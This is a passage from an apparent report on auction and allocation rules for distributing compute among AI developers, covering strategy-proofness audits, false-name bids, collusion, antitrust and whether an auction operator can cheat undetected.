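where u(v, b, sⱼ) is the gain of a developer with value v that bids b when the others have the values sⱼ in record j.

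Suppose values run from 0 to 10, the winner pays its own bid, and the highest rival value in four recorded auctions was 2, 4, 6 and 8. A developer that values the block at 10 and bids honestly wins every time but gains nothing. If it bids just above 6, it wins three times and gains almost 4 each time, an average of almost 3 across the four auctions. No other value or bid produces a larger average gain, so the estimate is 3. For a second-price auction with the same records, it would be zero.

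A computer cannot try every possible bid, and trial bids spaced too far apart can make the gain look smaller than it is. With trial bids of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, the auditor in this example would find a gain of 2.5 instead of 3. If the rival values all lay between 7.75 and 8.5, the auditor would find no gain with the same trial bids, although a bid just above 8.5 would bring almost 1.5. Balcan and colleagues prove how closely spaced the trial bids must be, depending on how tightly the jumps in a developer's gain cluster together.

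Because the formula takes the maximum over all values v, the auditor does not need to know what the developer under study wants. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* distinguishes this problem from that of a single advertiser that knows its own value and wants to know only how much it would lose by being honest at that value. But the auditor does need the other participants' true values, and if the rule rewards lying, the records probably contain lies. The auditor can replay the recorded bids unchanged and calculate what one developer could have gained against them, but the result holds only while the others keep bidding the same way.

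Balcan and colleagues also assume that participants' values are independent of one another. This is probably not true of AI developers, since a new generation of chips or a rival's release can raise everyone's demand for compute at once. The auditor can avoid the assumption by averaging over the developer's own value as well, but a large gain from misreporting at a few unusual values can then disappear in the average. No set of samples can establish full strategy-proofness, which also covers reports that nobody has yet made.

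The number of records is a further obstacle. The guaranteed margin of error includes the term

2 · √( ln(2n/δ) / (2N) ),

where δ is the accepted probability of a wrong result, on a scale where nobody can gain or lose more than 1. With 5 developers and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.03 after 10,000 rounds of allocation but 0.51 after 40, and a further term for the complexity of the rule comes on top. An online advertising exchange collects 10,000 records very quickly. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only a few dozen evaluations to draw on.

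Advertising is therefore where researchers have tried these methods on real data. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) examines an auction in which a machine-learned model first decides which ads can compete. The researchers replayed up to a million logged auction-ad pairs from each dataset, multiplying the ad's bid by 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2, and checked that an ad admitted at one bid was also admitted at every higher one. Unlike a test with uniformly random bids, this checks for violations around the bids that advertisers actually made. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) also uses simulated auctions to score how far a rule rewards honesty, without comparing it to a strategy-proof rule.

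A seller can also punish honesty later. Suppose A bids 10 million in a second-price auction and pays 8 million. The cloud company remembers the bid and refuses to sell A the next block for less than 9.5 million. Each auction is strategy-proof by itself, but A's honest bid in the first has cost it 1.5 million in the second. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) explains that honest bidding is the best strategy over time if each auction rewards it and a bidder's expected gain from it does not depend on the bidder's past bids. The paper develops tests that let a buyer check both conditions at once by varying its bids. On data from a major ad exchange, the tests could detect minimum prices that the seller adjusted in response to earlier bids.

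Such experiments are easy to get wrong. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) shows that adding a fixed amount to every bid can produce paradoxical results, because for some distributions of values a seller's most profitable minimum price falls when bids rise. Varying bids at random works only if the variation follows the categories into which the seller sorts its data. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, find that a buyer is less likely to detect the practice when the seller also adjusts its minimum prices for other business reasons. An AI developer that signs a few large compute contracts in a decade could not run these experiments. Its best protection is probably a published rule that bars the operator from using past bids to set later prices, with an auditor who can inspect how the operator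 set them.

### Whether developers report honestly

Participants do not always want a strategy-proof rule. Balcan and colleagues report that several large ad exchanges, including AppNexus and Index Exchange, had recently moved to auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, because ad buyers considered them more transparent. The winner of such an auction can check the bill against its own bid, whereas in a second-price auction the bill depends on another buyer's bid, which the winner cannot see.

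Participants also do not always report honestly when honesty is best. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, tested deferred acceptance, a procedure of provisional acceptances that is strategy-proof for applicants. They recruited 324 parents and 216 students and had them compete in groups of 18 for 18 places at seven imaginary schools. A third of the parents used deferred acceptance, and the others used two rules that reward some lies. The researchers told each parent what every school was worth to them, from £55 for the best to £2 for the worst. The researchers therefore knew everyone's true preferences, which no auditor of a real allocation does.

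Only 26 percent of the parents under deferred acceptance submitted their true ranking, although 88 percent had passed a quiz on how the procedure works. The rates under the two manipulable rules, 29 and 23 percent, were not significantly different. No parent under deferred acceptance got a better school by lying, as the theory guarantees, and 13 percent got a worse one because they lied. A common mistake was to lower the rank of a school that seemed out of reach. A small developer would make the same mistake if it ranked a sought-after evaluator low because it expected to lose the slot to a larger rival.

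Deferred acceptance produced no justified envy according to the rankings parents submitted, but Freer and colleagues estimate that it left 14 percent of parents with justified envy according to their true rankings. An auditor with complete records and a proof that the rule is strategy-proof would have wrongly certified the outcome.

These results may overstate the problem. Reports count toward the 26 percent only if they copy a seven-place ranking perfectly, and most deviations didn't change the result for the person who made them. Freer and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with deferred acceptance in which honesty ranged from 16 percent to more than 90 percent, so the design matters a great deal. AI developers may also be more honest because they can hire advisers and have far more than £55 at stake. But participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to report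 honestly, and halving the payments made no significant difference among students. We therefore can't safely assume that clever people with a lot of money at stake will be honest just because a theorem shows that honesty is in their interest.

An operator can make the advantage of honesty easier to see by choosing a rule that meets a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, which the economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017. A rule meets it if, at every point where a participant might first depart from honesty, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. The sealed second-price auction doesn't meet this standard. If A values a block at 10, an honest bid may lose and gain nothing, while a bid of 9 might win at a price of zero and gain 10. Honesty is still best, but A has to compare the two bids case by case to see that.

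An auction with a rising price passes this test. The operator raises the price until only one bidder remains, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival left. While the price is below 10, A cannot do worse by staying than by leaving, and once it is above 10, A can only lose by staying. In Li's laboratory experiments, people followed the honest strategy more often in these auctions than in sealed-bid auctions.

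Serial choice also has a simple version, in which the evaluator contacts each developer when its turn comes and offers the remaining slots. The developer only has to pick the one it likes best. If developers instead submit full rankings in advance, they have to trust the evaluator to apply them correctly, and some may misreport their preferences to try to get a better slot. The disadvantage of the simple version is that later developers learn which slots their rivals have taken.

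Even these rules reward honesty only among the kinds of participants their designers had in mind. Balcan and colleagues cite the American auction that bought broadcasting licences back from television stations. It could be manipulated because many owners held several stations, although some had praised it as obviously incentive compatible.

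## Blocking rivals, collusion and false identities

A proof that an allocation rule rewards honesty usually doesn't cover developers that want to hold back a rival, collude or take part under several names. Some AI developers have subsidiaries or hold stakes in other developers, and a few large companies that bid against each other in every auction may learn to cooperate.

### Bidding to keep compute from a rival

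An auction has externalities when a bidder cares which of the others wins. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) points out that this happens when bidders still have to deal with one another after the auction. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts with the arsenal that Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons, but they paid Ukraine while it dismantled them because they feared other countries would get them.

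Suppose a cloud company sells one block of compute in a second-price auction. The block is worth $4 million to developer A, $8 million to B and $6 million to C. A would also lose $7 million in business if B got the block, but nothing if C did. B and C care only about their own use and bid what the block is worth to them. A can outbid B, pay $8 million and end up $4 million worse off, or let B win and end up $7 million worse off. A should bid up to $11 million (the block's $4 million value plus the $7 million loss avoided) to keep the block from B.

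If B doesn't take part, a bid of 11 is a mistake, because A wins and pays C's bid of 6 for a block worth 4 to A. With a bid of 4, A would have lost the block to C and paid nothing. A's best bid depends on which rival it has to beat, so no single bid is always best and the auction is no longer strategy-proof for A.

When all three take part and A bids 11, A wins the block despite having the least use for it. An auditor who read the bids as values would conclude that A had the most use for it. Whether B should have won instead depends on whose losses count. Jehiel and colleagues count everyone's, so a win for B is worth only 8 − 7 = 1 in total, compared with 4 for A and 6 for C. A public body might well ignore A's loss, since A may lose business simply because customers prefer B's new model.

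*Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) found that some bidders may do best not to bid at all. If C would also lose 7 from B winning, developer A can stay out and hope that C pays to stop B. An auditor who sees that A did not bid cannot tell whether A was relying on C or did not need the compute.

Even developers that don't compete for customers may care who wins an auction if they expect to meet in another one. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) gives an example with two items sold one after the other. Suppose A values each of two blocks at 5, while B wants only one and values it at 4. If A wins the first block, B still bids for the second, and A has to pay 4 for it. If B wins the first, A gets the second for nothing. Winning the first block therefore costs A 4 in the second auction, so A should bid only 1 for it, and B wins a block that A values more.

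When developers don't pay for slots, one can block a rival without losing anything itself. Under serial choice, for example, a developer that hardly cares whether it gets March or April can take March because a rival needs it. The operator can reduce the temptation to do this by keeping developers' release plans confidential and reassigning unused slots.

### Reports about who else wins

One fix is to let developers report a payoff for each possible outcome instead of a single number. In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999), each of N bidders reports payoffs for N + 1 outcomes, in which either the seller keeps the item or one of the bidders gets it. The VCG rule, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others, can use these reports.

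In the example, A reports 4 if it wins, −7 if B wins and 0 if C wins. Everyone's reports add up to 4 if A wins, 1 if B wins and 6 if C wins, so C gets the block. C pays 4, because without C's report the block would have gone to A, which values it at 4. A pays 2, because without A's report the block would have gone to B, which values it at 8, instead of C, which values it at 6. A gets no compute for its 2, but it would do worse by paying 8 for the block or by losing 7 if B wins. Honest reporting is again the best strategy for each developer.

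The richer reports have drawbacks. With ten different blocks and five developers, there are 6¹⁰ possible outcomes, more than 60 million, and a developer could in principle have a different payoff for each. *Combinatorial Auctions with Conflict-Based Externalities* (2015) identifies this complexity as the main difficulty and studies a simpler model, in which a graph records the conflicts between bidders. The reports also reveal which rival each developer fears. And A pays 2 to keep compute from a competitor, which a competition authority might well want to stop.

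The seller can exploit those fears as well. In the revenue-maximising auction that Jehiel and colleagues design, the seller announces that if a developer stays away, the block will go to the rival that developer fears most. A will pay almost 7 to avoid that. The seller gives C the block for nearly 6 and collects nearly 13 in all, although no developer values the block at more than 8. The outcome is efficient by their measure, and taking part is best for every developer whatever the others do. An operator could therefore pass an audit of both properties while collecting money from developers by threatening to supply the rivals they fear most.

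That version requires the seller to know every developer's losses, but the problem remains when that information is private. In another of their examples, two buyers each value the item at between 0 and 1, and each would cause the other a loss of between 0 and 1 by winning it, with all amounts equally likely. Each buyer pays at least 1/8, even with no chance of winning, and the seller collects about 1.11 on average, more than the item could be worth to either buyer.

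*When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* proposes a second-price auction with entry fees that adjusts each loser's payment to compensate it for the harm it suffers. A would receive 7 if B won, so it would have no reason to block B and would bid 4. B would then win and pay 6. But the cloud company would pay out more than it took in unless the entry fees covered the difference. It would also need to know that A's loss is 7, because if it relied on A's own report, A could gain by claiming 9.

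A published cap on each developer's share is probably more practical. It limits both what A has to fear from B and how much A can buy to block others, and an auditor can check it from the final allocation alone. But a developer can evade a cap by buying through a second company.

### One developer under several names

A bidder can gain by using extra names even without a cap. Suppose a cloud company sells two blocks under the VCG rule. X needs both for a training run, so it values the pair at 10 and a single block at nothing. Y values each block at 4 and the pair at 8. If both bid honestly, X wins the pair and pays 8.

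Suppose Y enters as two companies. Y1 bids 9 for the first block and Y2 bids 9 for the second, so together they beat X by 18 to 10. Without Y1, X would have won, and the total value to the other bidders would have been 10. With Y1, that total is 9, all from Y2. Y1 therefore pays the difference of 1, and by the same reasoning so does Y2. Y gets both blocks, which are together worth 8 to it, for a total of 2, while X, which values them more, gets nothing. An auditor would see three bidders, correctly calculated prices and an allocation with the highest total declared value.

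The trick is risky. If X valued the pair at 17, Y1 and Y2 would still win, but each would pay 8, and Y would lose 8. Y comes out ahead only if X's value is below 13. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) proves that VCG still achieves the highest total value when all bidders are cautious in a sense that rules out such overbidding. Splitting can also be profitable without overbidding. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which a bidder values each of two goods at 7 and faces a rival that bids 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 under one name, but only 10, or 5 per good, if it uses two names and bids 7 for one good under each.

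Yokoo and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if every participant does best by reporting honestly under a single name. They prove that no such rule for auctions of bundles can always be efficient. Using the numbers from the example, suppose first that Y1 and Y2 really are separate developers that value one block each at 9. An efficient rule must give the blocks to them instead of X. It can charge each of them only about 1, since either would still have won with a bid just above 1. Now suppose a single developer values each block at 9 and the pair at 18. The rule can charge it only about 2, because at a higher price it would split into two names. But then the real Y can claim to be that developer and get both blocks for about 2, although efficiency requires them to go to X.

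VCG is safe from false names if the blocks are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one block never makes a developer want another block less. Identical racks are substitutes if each additional rack is worth no more to a developer than the one before. This may be true for a developer with many small experiments, but not for one that needs a whole cluster for a single run.

*Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that, under conditions it describes as mild, no false-name-proof rule for m different goods can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible total value. This limit is two thirds for two blocks and about 18 percent for ten. The simplest false-name-proof rule sells everything as one bundle in a second-price auction and guarantees only 1/m. It would give X both blocks, and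 Y could gain nothing from a second name, but a small developer that wanted one block could not buy just one.

*False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) argues that this sacrifice is too great and that it is better to keep VCG and tolerate some false names. Suppose a block never adds more than α times as much value to a larger holding as to a smaller one. If bidders' reports respect the same limit and no bidder risks a loss, VCG achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the highest total value in equilibrium, however many names bidders use. For α = 2, that is a third, even with ten blocks. The guarantee does not apply with a developer like X, for which one block is worth nothing and a second adds 10. Even when total value stays high, an auditor cannot base fairness checks on reports from developers that do not exist.

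False names also undermine simpler rules. A developer that enters a four-way lottery under two names raises its chance of winning from 1/4 to 2/5. In the earlier example, where the joint test date is the median of the requested dates, the developer that wants day 30 can move the date from day 20 to day 30 by entering two affiliates that also request day 30.

The operator could find some affiliates in company registers, but it would have to decide in advance how large a stake makes two companies one participant. A laboratory that a cloud company owns outright is clearly part of that company. Anthropic is a harder case because it makes its own decisions, but its investors Google and Amazon stand to gain when it gets compute. Registers also would not show that an unrelated firm was bidding on a developer's behalf for a fee.

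The operator can also charge a fee for each name. In the example, a fee of more than 3 per name would deter Y, because two names would then cost more than the 6 it gains. The same fee would also keep out an honest small developer that expected to gain less than 3. Requiring applicants to have a resource, instead of charging them a fee, may not work at all. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines the case in which an attacker pays for a resource once and uses it for many identities. For instance, if an evaluator requires every applicant to have a secure testing facility, one facility could serve ten subsidiaries.

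Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* may offer the most useful idea for an auditor. The operator looks at the reports first, then checks only certain groups of them for common ownership and discards some of the reports if it finds any. In the example, it needs to check only whether Y1 and Y2 have the same owner, since neither could have beaten X alone. With a handful of large developers, such checks should be affordable.

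### Developers that act together

Separate developers can also coordinate, even without changing who gets what. In another example from Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values two goods at 10 and 9, the other values them at 9 and 10, and both value the pair at 18. Under VCG with honest reports, each gets its favourite, pays 8 and gains 2. If each pretends to want only its favourite, the allocation stays the same, but both pay nothing and gain 10 each. The deal requires no payments between them, and neither would gain by breaking it, because a bidder's own report affects only what the other pays.

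Group strategy-proofness rules out such deals. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) uses the strong version, under which no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. The weaker version rules out only deals from which every member gains. In that paper's setting, if no pair can manipulate a rule, no larger group can either. This makes the property much easier to check, because 20 developers can form 190 pairs but more than a million groups.

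Letting developers choose slots one at a time in a fixed order meets the strong version if they are never indifferent between slots. The first developer gets its favourite slot, so any other choice would hurt it. The second then gets its favourite of the remaining slots, so the same is true of it, and so on down the order.

Deferred acceptance does not meet this condition, because a developer can help others by not applying, at no loss to itself. Suppose evaluators X and Y have one slot each, and developers A and C prefer X while B prefers Y. From highest to lowest, X's priority order is B, C, A, and Y's is A, B, C. If all three apply and report honestly, C displaces A at X, A then displaces B at Y, and B displaces C at X. A ends up at Y, B at X, and C with nothing. If C never applies, A gets X and B gets Y, so both get their first choice and C is no worse off. C may therefore agree not to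 apply in return for a favour. C would have a justified complaint about the result, since it had priority over A at X, but the records would show no application from C.

In *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in the Allocation of Discrete Resources*, Pycia and Ünver (2020) study efficient rules that assign one item to each participant without payments. They show that such a rule is group strategy-proof exactly when it is strategy-proof and an auditor can refute any wrong outcome by comparing it with just one alternative. An operator that allocates evaluation slots with a rule of this kind gets both resistance to group manipulation and easy auditing. However, the rule can use only participants' rankings of the items. Pycia and Ünver show in *Ordinal Simplicity and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* that no group strategy-proof rule can take account of how strongly a participant prefers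 one item to another.

These definitions do not cover side payments. If A chooses first and B second, B can pay A to leave the March slot free. In the auction that Jehiel and colleagues design, deals among bidders who cannot pay one another are unstable, because some members gain by breaking them. If bidders can pay one another, some deal makes its members better off under almost any rule, unless one buyer values the item far more than everything else at stake. AI companies already invest in one another and rent each other's compute, so a side payment could easily look like an ordinary contract.

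### What bids can reveal, and the antitrust problem

An auditor might look for the kinds of collusion seen in spectrum auctions. Klemperer (2002) describes an auction of ten blocks in which Mannesmann and T-Mobil stopped competing after two rounds and each took half at the same low price. T-Mobil understood that if it kept bidding on Mannesmann's half, Mannesmann would retaliate by bidding on T-Mobil's. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* reports that bidders in American auctions used the last digits of their bids to warn others off particular licences. For instance, a company that wanted lot 378 could outbid its rival on another lot with a price ending in 378.

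In compute auctions, an auditor could likewise look for unusual final digits in bids, sudden bids on a rival's usual blocks, and equal splits at low prices. The auditor could also check whether developers that dropped out later rented capacity from the winner. An operator can prevent some of the signalling by requiring round bids and hiding bidders' names. Sealed bids would prevent more of it, since bidders would have no time to threaten or reply to each other. But they would lose the main advantage of a rising-price auction, which is that bidders can more easily see that honest bidding is in their interest.

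None of these patterns proves collusion. In the VCG example, two honest developers that each needed only one block would submit exactly the same reports as the two colluders, so that auction's bids couldn't distinguish the two cases. A longer record helps, but false alarms remain a problem. Suppose developers rig one auction in twenty, and a statistical test flags 80 percent of rigged auctions and 5 percent of clean ones. Out of 1,000 auctions, it would flag 40 rigged ones and about 48 clean ones, so more than half the alarms would be false. To estimate the real rates, researchers would need many auctions in which investigators had later established whether developers colluded, and large compute sales are too rare for that. A flag therefore justifies inspecting contracts and correspondence, but not imposing a penalty.

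Publishing every bid would help outsiders audit an auction, but it would also help colluders check that their partners had kept their promises. Delaying publication, or giving only an auditor full access, reduces this risk.

Competition law deters side payments and bid rigging, but it also makes honest coordination harder. Authorities in the United States and the European Union treat agreements between competitors to divide markets or limit output as serious offences. Suppose five developers set up a clearing house, report their needs to it and accept the shares it calculates. Even if the allocation rule is fair and the reports are honest, rivals have agreed on how much of an essential input each will get. The reports could also reveal when each developer plans to train its next model.

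The arrangement would probably be easier to defend if an independent operator or a public body chose the rule, kept reports confidential and admitted new developers on the same terms. The developers should not negotiate the shares or the weights that determine them. An auditor would have to examine how the operator chose the rule as well as whether the operator followed it, because the largest developers could collude over the rule and then report their needs honestly.

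## When the operator of an auction can break its own rules undetected

An independent operator makes it harder for developers to divide a market among themselves, but the developers then have to trust the operator to follow the rules it announced. In a confidential auction, a developer knows only what it bid, whether it won and what it paid, so the operator can cheat in ways that no single developer would notice.

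In the earlier example of a second-price auction for a block of compute, A, B and C honestly bid $10 million, $8 million and $5 million. A should win and pay $8 million. But the operator could tell A that the second-highest bid was $9.9 million and charge that amount, gaining an extra $1.9 million. A would have no grounds to object, because a rival could well have bid that much. B and C would see only that they lost, as they would have if the operator had followed the rules.

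Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, proposed a test for whether an auction's rules give the operator a reason to cheat in this way. In their model, the operator contacts each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A bidder's observation has an innocent explanation if the announced rule would have produced it for some set of values for the other bidders. A deviation from the rule is safe if every bidder's observation has an innocent explanation, whatever the true values are. An auction is credible if no safe deviation would increase the operator's expected earnings. The test therefore applies even to an operator that would cheat whenever it was profitable.

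The operator can also mislead participants during the auction. Suppose a compute broker lets a seller name a price, passes it on to one buyer and takes a 10 percent commission. If the seller asks for $5 million, the broker can quote the buyer $6 million and keep the difference. The seller and the buyer each see a plausible price.

Bidders make it harder for the operator to cheat undetected when they share their records, because its account must then be consistent with all of them. If only A and B share theirs, the operator can still claim that C's bid set the price of 9.9. Once C joins them, the operator can explain the price only with a phantom bid from a developer that does not exist.

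### Why no sealed auction is both honest and credible

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it would notice any overcharge. The operator could sell to a lower bidder without anyone noticing, but it would earn less. In 1961, William Vickrey, the economist who first analysed the second-price auction, called the first-price auction "automatically self-policing". Its weakness is that developers bid less than the access is worth to them.

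An auction with a rising price resists cheating for a different reason. The operator does not know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose the operator knows only that each developer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12. C leaves at 5 and B at 8, so the operator should now sell to A for 8. It could instead pretend that B is still bidding and raise the price to 9. A's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12, so A would stay with probability 3/4, and the operator's expected revenue would be 9 × 3/4 = 6.75, which is less than 8. If A left, the operator could not come back with a new offer, because A would realise that there had been no rival.

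At low prices, the operator can expect more revenue by cheating. If B and C both leave at 2, selling immediately brings 2, while pretending that a rival stays in until the price reaches 6 brings an expected 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. In this example, 6 is the best price to demand from a sole remaining bidder whenever the others have left below it. The rising-price auction is therefore credible only if the operator announces a minimum price of 6 from the start. If a public programme set a lower minimum to help small developers, an operator that wanted more revenue could gain by cheating in this way.

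The three auctions compare as follows, provided that each has the minimum price that maximises the operator's revenue.

| Auction | Each developer bids once | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rising price | No | Yes | Yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove that no revenue-maximising auction can have all three properties when there is one item for sale and only the winner pays. They also assume that the operator wants revenue and that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, which must satisfy a technical regularity condition.

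Part of the reasoning concerns auctions in which every developer submits a single sealed bid. Suppose A bids 10 and might owe either 8 or 9.9, depending on what the others bid. The operator would always charge 9.9, because A can't see the other bids and some set of them would explain that price. In a credible sealed auction, the winner's price can therefore depend only on its own bid. But if the price rises with the winner's own bid, a developer can gain by bidding less than its true value. A strategy-proof auction has to base the price on the other bids, so a sealed auction can't be both strategy-proof and credible.

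The rising-price auction avoids the conflict because A can still refuse the price while rivals' bids are affecting it. To prove that the auction is credible, start from the fact that whatever safe deviation the operator tries, a developer still does best to stay until the price reaches its value and then leave. If such a deviation raised the operator's expected revenue, the operator could have announced the altered procedure as its official rule, and developers would have bid in the same way. The original auction would then not have maximised revenue, which contradicts the assumption that it did.

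A credible auction may still treat developers unequally. If the operator believes that large developers tend to value compute more, the auction that maximises its revenue raises the price faster for them. Akbarpour and Li describe a bidder that must offer $100 to beat a rival's $50. Such an auction is also credible, so evidence that an operator follows its rule doesn't show that the rule is fair. Large bidders can sometimes avoid the higher prices by hiding their identity, but this would conflict with the ownership checks that protect an auction against false names.

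The result extends to sales of several blocks. In *Supplement to “Credible Auctions”*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) construct a rising-price auction that is credible, strategy-proof and revenue-maximising for a wide class of limits on who can win together. For instance, an operator could sell ten blocks and let established developers win at most six. The construction assumes that each developer wants a single block or a single fixed package, so it does not cover a developer that would buy more or less depending on the price.

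They also relax the assumption that values are independent, which is doubtful for AI developers. When high values tend to occur together, a modified rising-price auction is still credible. It sets the minimum price for the last remaining developer based on the prices at which the others dropped out. It earns as much as any auction in which no bidder pays more than its value and each bidder does best by being honest, even after learning the others' values.

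### Sellers with a private use for the chips

First-price auctions lose their protection when the seller has private information about its own costs. For a cloud company that also trains AI models, the cost of selling a block includes what it could have earned by using the block itself. Developers can't observe that figure. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows how a seller can exploit this.

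In one example, two bidders each value the good at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a minimum price of 1, and a bidder who values the good at 2 then bids 5/3 (about 1.67). A seller with a cost of 0.7 should set a minimum price of 2.

Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder has offered 1.67. If the seller follows the rule, it will earn 1.67 whatever the second bidder does. But it can tell the second bidder that its cost is 0.7 and the minimum price is 2. Half the time, the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller still has the first offer, so it earns about 1.83 on average. Both bidders see what they would have seen from some honest seller. Bidders who expect this will lower their bids, so the seller eventually earns less because it can't prove it is honest.

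A seller can also cheat when no early bid has met the minimum price, by quietly lowering that price for the last bidder. The last bidder still bids aggressively because it believes it has competition. Together, these two deviations make cheating profitable in almost every revenue-maximising first-price auction of this kind, where costs and values can vary continuously. Banchio and colleagues also prove that no auction with a single round of private bids can be both credible and revenue-maximising when the seller's cost is private.

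A simpler first-price auction remains credible, but it earns less than the theoretical maximum. The seller sets the same range of permitted bids for everyone, regardless of its own cost, and keeps only the right to withdraw the item if the best bid is below that cost. The rising-price auction can still earn the maximum, because a seller that has found one willing bidder does better by letting a second bidder compete against the first than by quoting the second an inflated minimum.

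Announcing the minimum price publicly, to everyone at once, also solves the problem for the first-price auction, and a cloud company could do this at almost no cost. However, the company could still strike a deal with one developer before the announcement. Banchio and colleagues find that the rising-price auction withstands even such a deal.

### Whether sellers cheat when they can

These results assume that operators cheat whenever it is profitable. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) tested this assumption in a laboratory with 285 people. Each auction had two buyers, whose values were random whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a seller who kept the revenue. Participants played ten rounds with new, anonymous partners each time, so sellers had no reputation to protect.

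One group used a first-price auction, and another used a second-price auction that a computer enforced. In a third group, the instructions described the second-price rule, but the seller saw both bids and could choose either buyer as the winner and any price up to the winner's bid. Buyers knew the seller could do this. In theory, sellers should always charge the winner's full bid, and buyers should respond by bidding half their value, as in a first-price auction.

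Most sellers cheated, though usually by less than they could have. Of the 48 sellers with the power to overcharge, 23 did so in every round, 22 in some rounds and 3 never. On average, sellers took 60 percent of the gap between the two bids, and only six took the whole gap every time. They were more likely to cheat when the gap was larger. Most of those who cheated had been honest in a separate task that paid them more for lying. In that task, 43 of the 48 sellers reported a number truthfully, and at least 40 of those 43 went on to overcharge someone.

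Buyers bid about 83 percent of their value on average when the seller could cheat, compared with 101 percent when the computer enforced the rule and 74 percent in the first-price auction. The second-price rule rewards honest bidding only if bidders trust the operator to follow it, so when they doubt the operator, their bids tell an auditor less about what developers want. This would happen even with an honest operator, because bidders could not distinguish it from a dishonest one.

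Sellers earned an average of 53 tokens when they could cheat and 36 when they could not. They earned 50 in the first-price auction, and the difference from 53 was not statistically significant in the last five rounds. An operator might therefore do almost as well by switching to a first-price auction, without any cheating to conceal.

Dianat and Freer then recruited 72 more people and gave sellers the same powers without mentioning any second-price rule. These sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers bid only 75 percent of their value. Announcing a rule thus restrained sellers somewhat even though nobody enforced it. Counting on the same restraint from a company would be risky, because its managers answer to shareholders and may leave pricing to software. But a cloud company also deals with the same few developers for years and has much more to lose if exposed.

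### Shared capacity, commissions and hidden supply

Compute can usually be divided among developers, who share racks, network links and power supplies, so one developer's use limits what others can have. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the impossibility result to such markets. In a polymatroidal market, each group of buyers can draw only a limited total, and adding a buyer to a large group raises its limit by no more than adding the same buyer to a smaller group within it.

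In a worked example, two buyers share a server. Either could use 2 units alone, but together they can use only 3. The first bids 10 per unit and the second bids 5, so the first gets 2 units and the second gets 1. The second buyer would have had 2 units if the first were absent, so it loses one unit, which it valued at 5, and the first buyer pays that amount. If the operator changes the second bid from 5 to 6, the allocation stays the same, but the first buyer pays 6 and cannot tell that the second bid only 5.

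The impossibility holds only when there is real competition between buyers. If everyone knows that one buyer's value is between 10 and 11 per unit and the other's is between 1 and 2, an operator that wants the most revenue charges the first buyer 10 per unit, whatever the second bids. The operator therefore gains nothing by changing the second bid.

Lovén and colleagues also simulated two such markets, one with 135 buyers and one with 68, to measure how much an operator could gain. Raising real buyers' bids to inflate the prices others paid brought in about 0.003 to 0.02 percent of the expected total value that buyers got from the service. The gain was small because, with so many buyers, neighbouring bids were close together and the operator couldn't raise one far without changing who won. Phantom bids brought in about 0.9 to 2.2 percent. The most profitable phantom bid is just too low to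 win, and it raises the price for every winner who competes for the same capacity. Neither method worked when winners paid their own bids.

These percentages probably understate the danger in a large sale of compute, which might attract only a handful of developers. With fewer bidders, the gaps between bids are usually wider, which leaves more room for a false one. In the auction with A, B and C, the false bid of 9.9 brings the operator an extra $1.9 million from a block worth $10 million to its winner, or 19 percent of that value.

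One remedy is to take away the operator's reason to cheat. Lovén and colleagues prove that the VCG auction becomes credible if the operator earns only a fixed fee for each unit delivered. The result also requires that buyers' payments go straight to the resource owners, that the operator have no stake in the resources and no ties to any buyer, and that demand be high enough to use all the capacity.

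This guarantee fails if the operator keeps even a small share of the payments. An operator with a 5 percent commission would earn $95,000 by overcharging A $1.9 million. As Lovén and colleagues point out, marketplaces funded by commissions therefore always have a motive to inflate prices. In the model, any commission is enough to break the guarantee because the model leaves out penalties and reputation. In practice, the risk of losing customers might deter an operator with a small commission from overcharging.

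An honest operator can also run a fair auction on false information about supply. Suppose a supplier has two identical blocks, each developer wants one, and C now values a block at 3 instead of 5. With both blocks on sale, A and B win and each pays C's bid of 3, for a total of 6. If the supplier claims to have only one block, A wins it and pays B's bid of 8. The supplier earns 2 more by hiding one block, while the total value of the allocation falls from 18 to 10. Separating the operator from the payments doesn't help if the money still goes to the supplier. Cryptographic commitments, which offer a way around the original impossibility result, don't help either, because the operator did run the auction correctly for one block.

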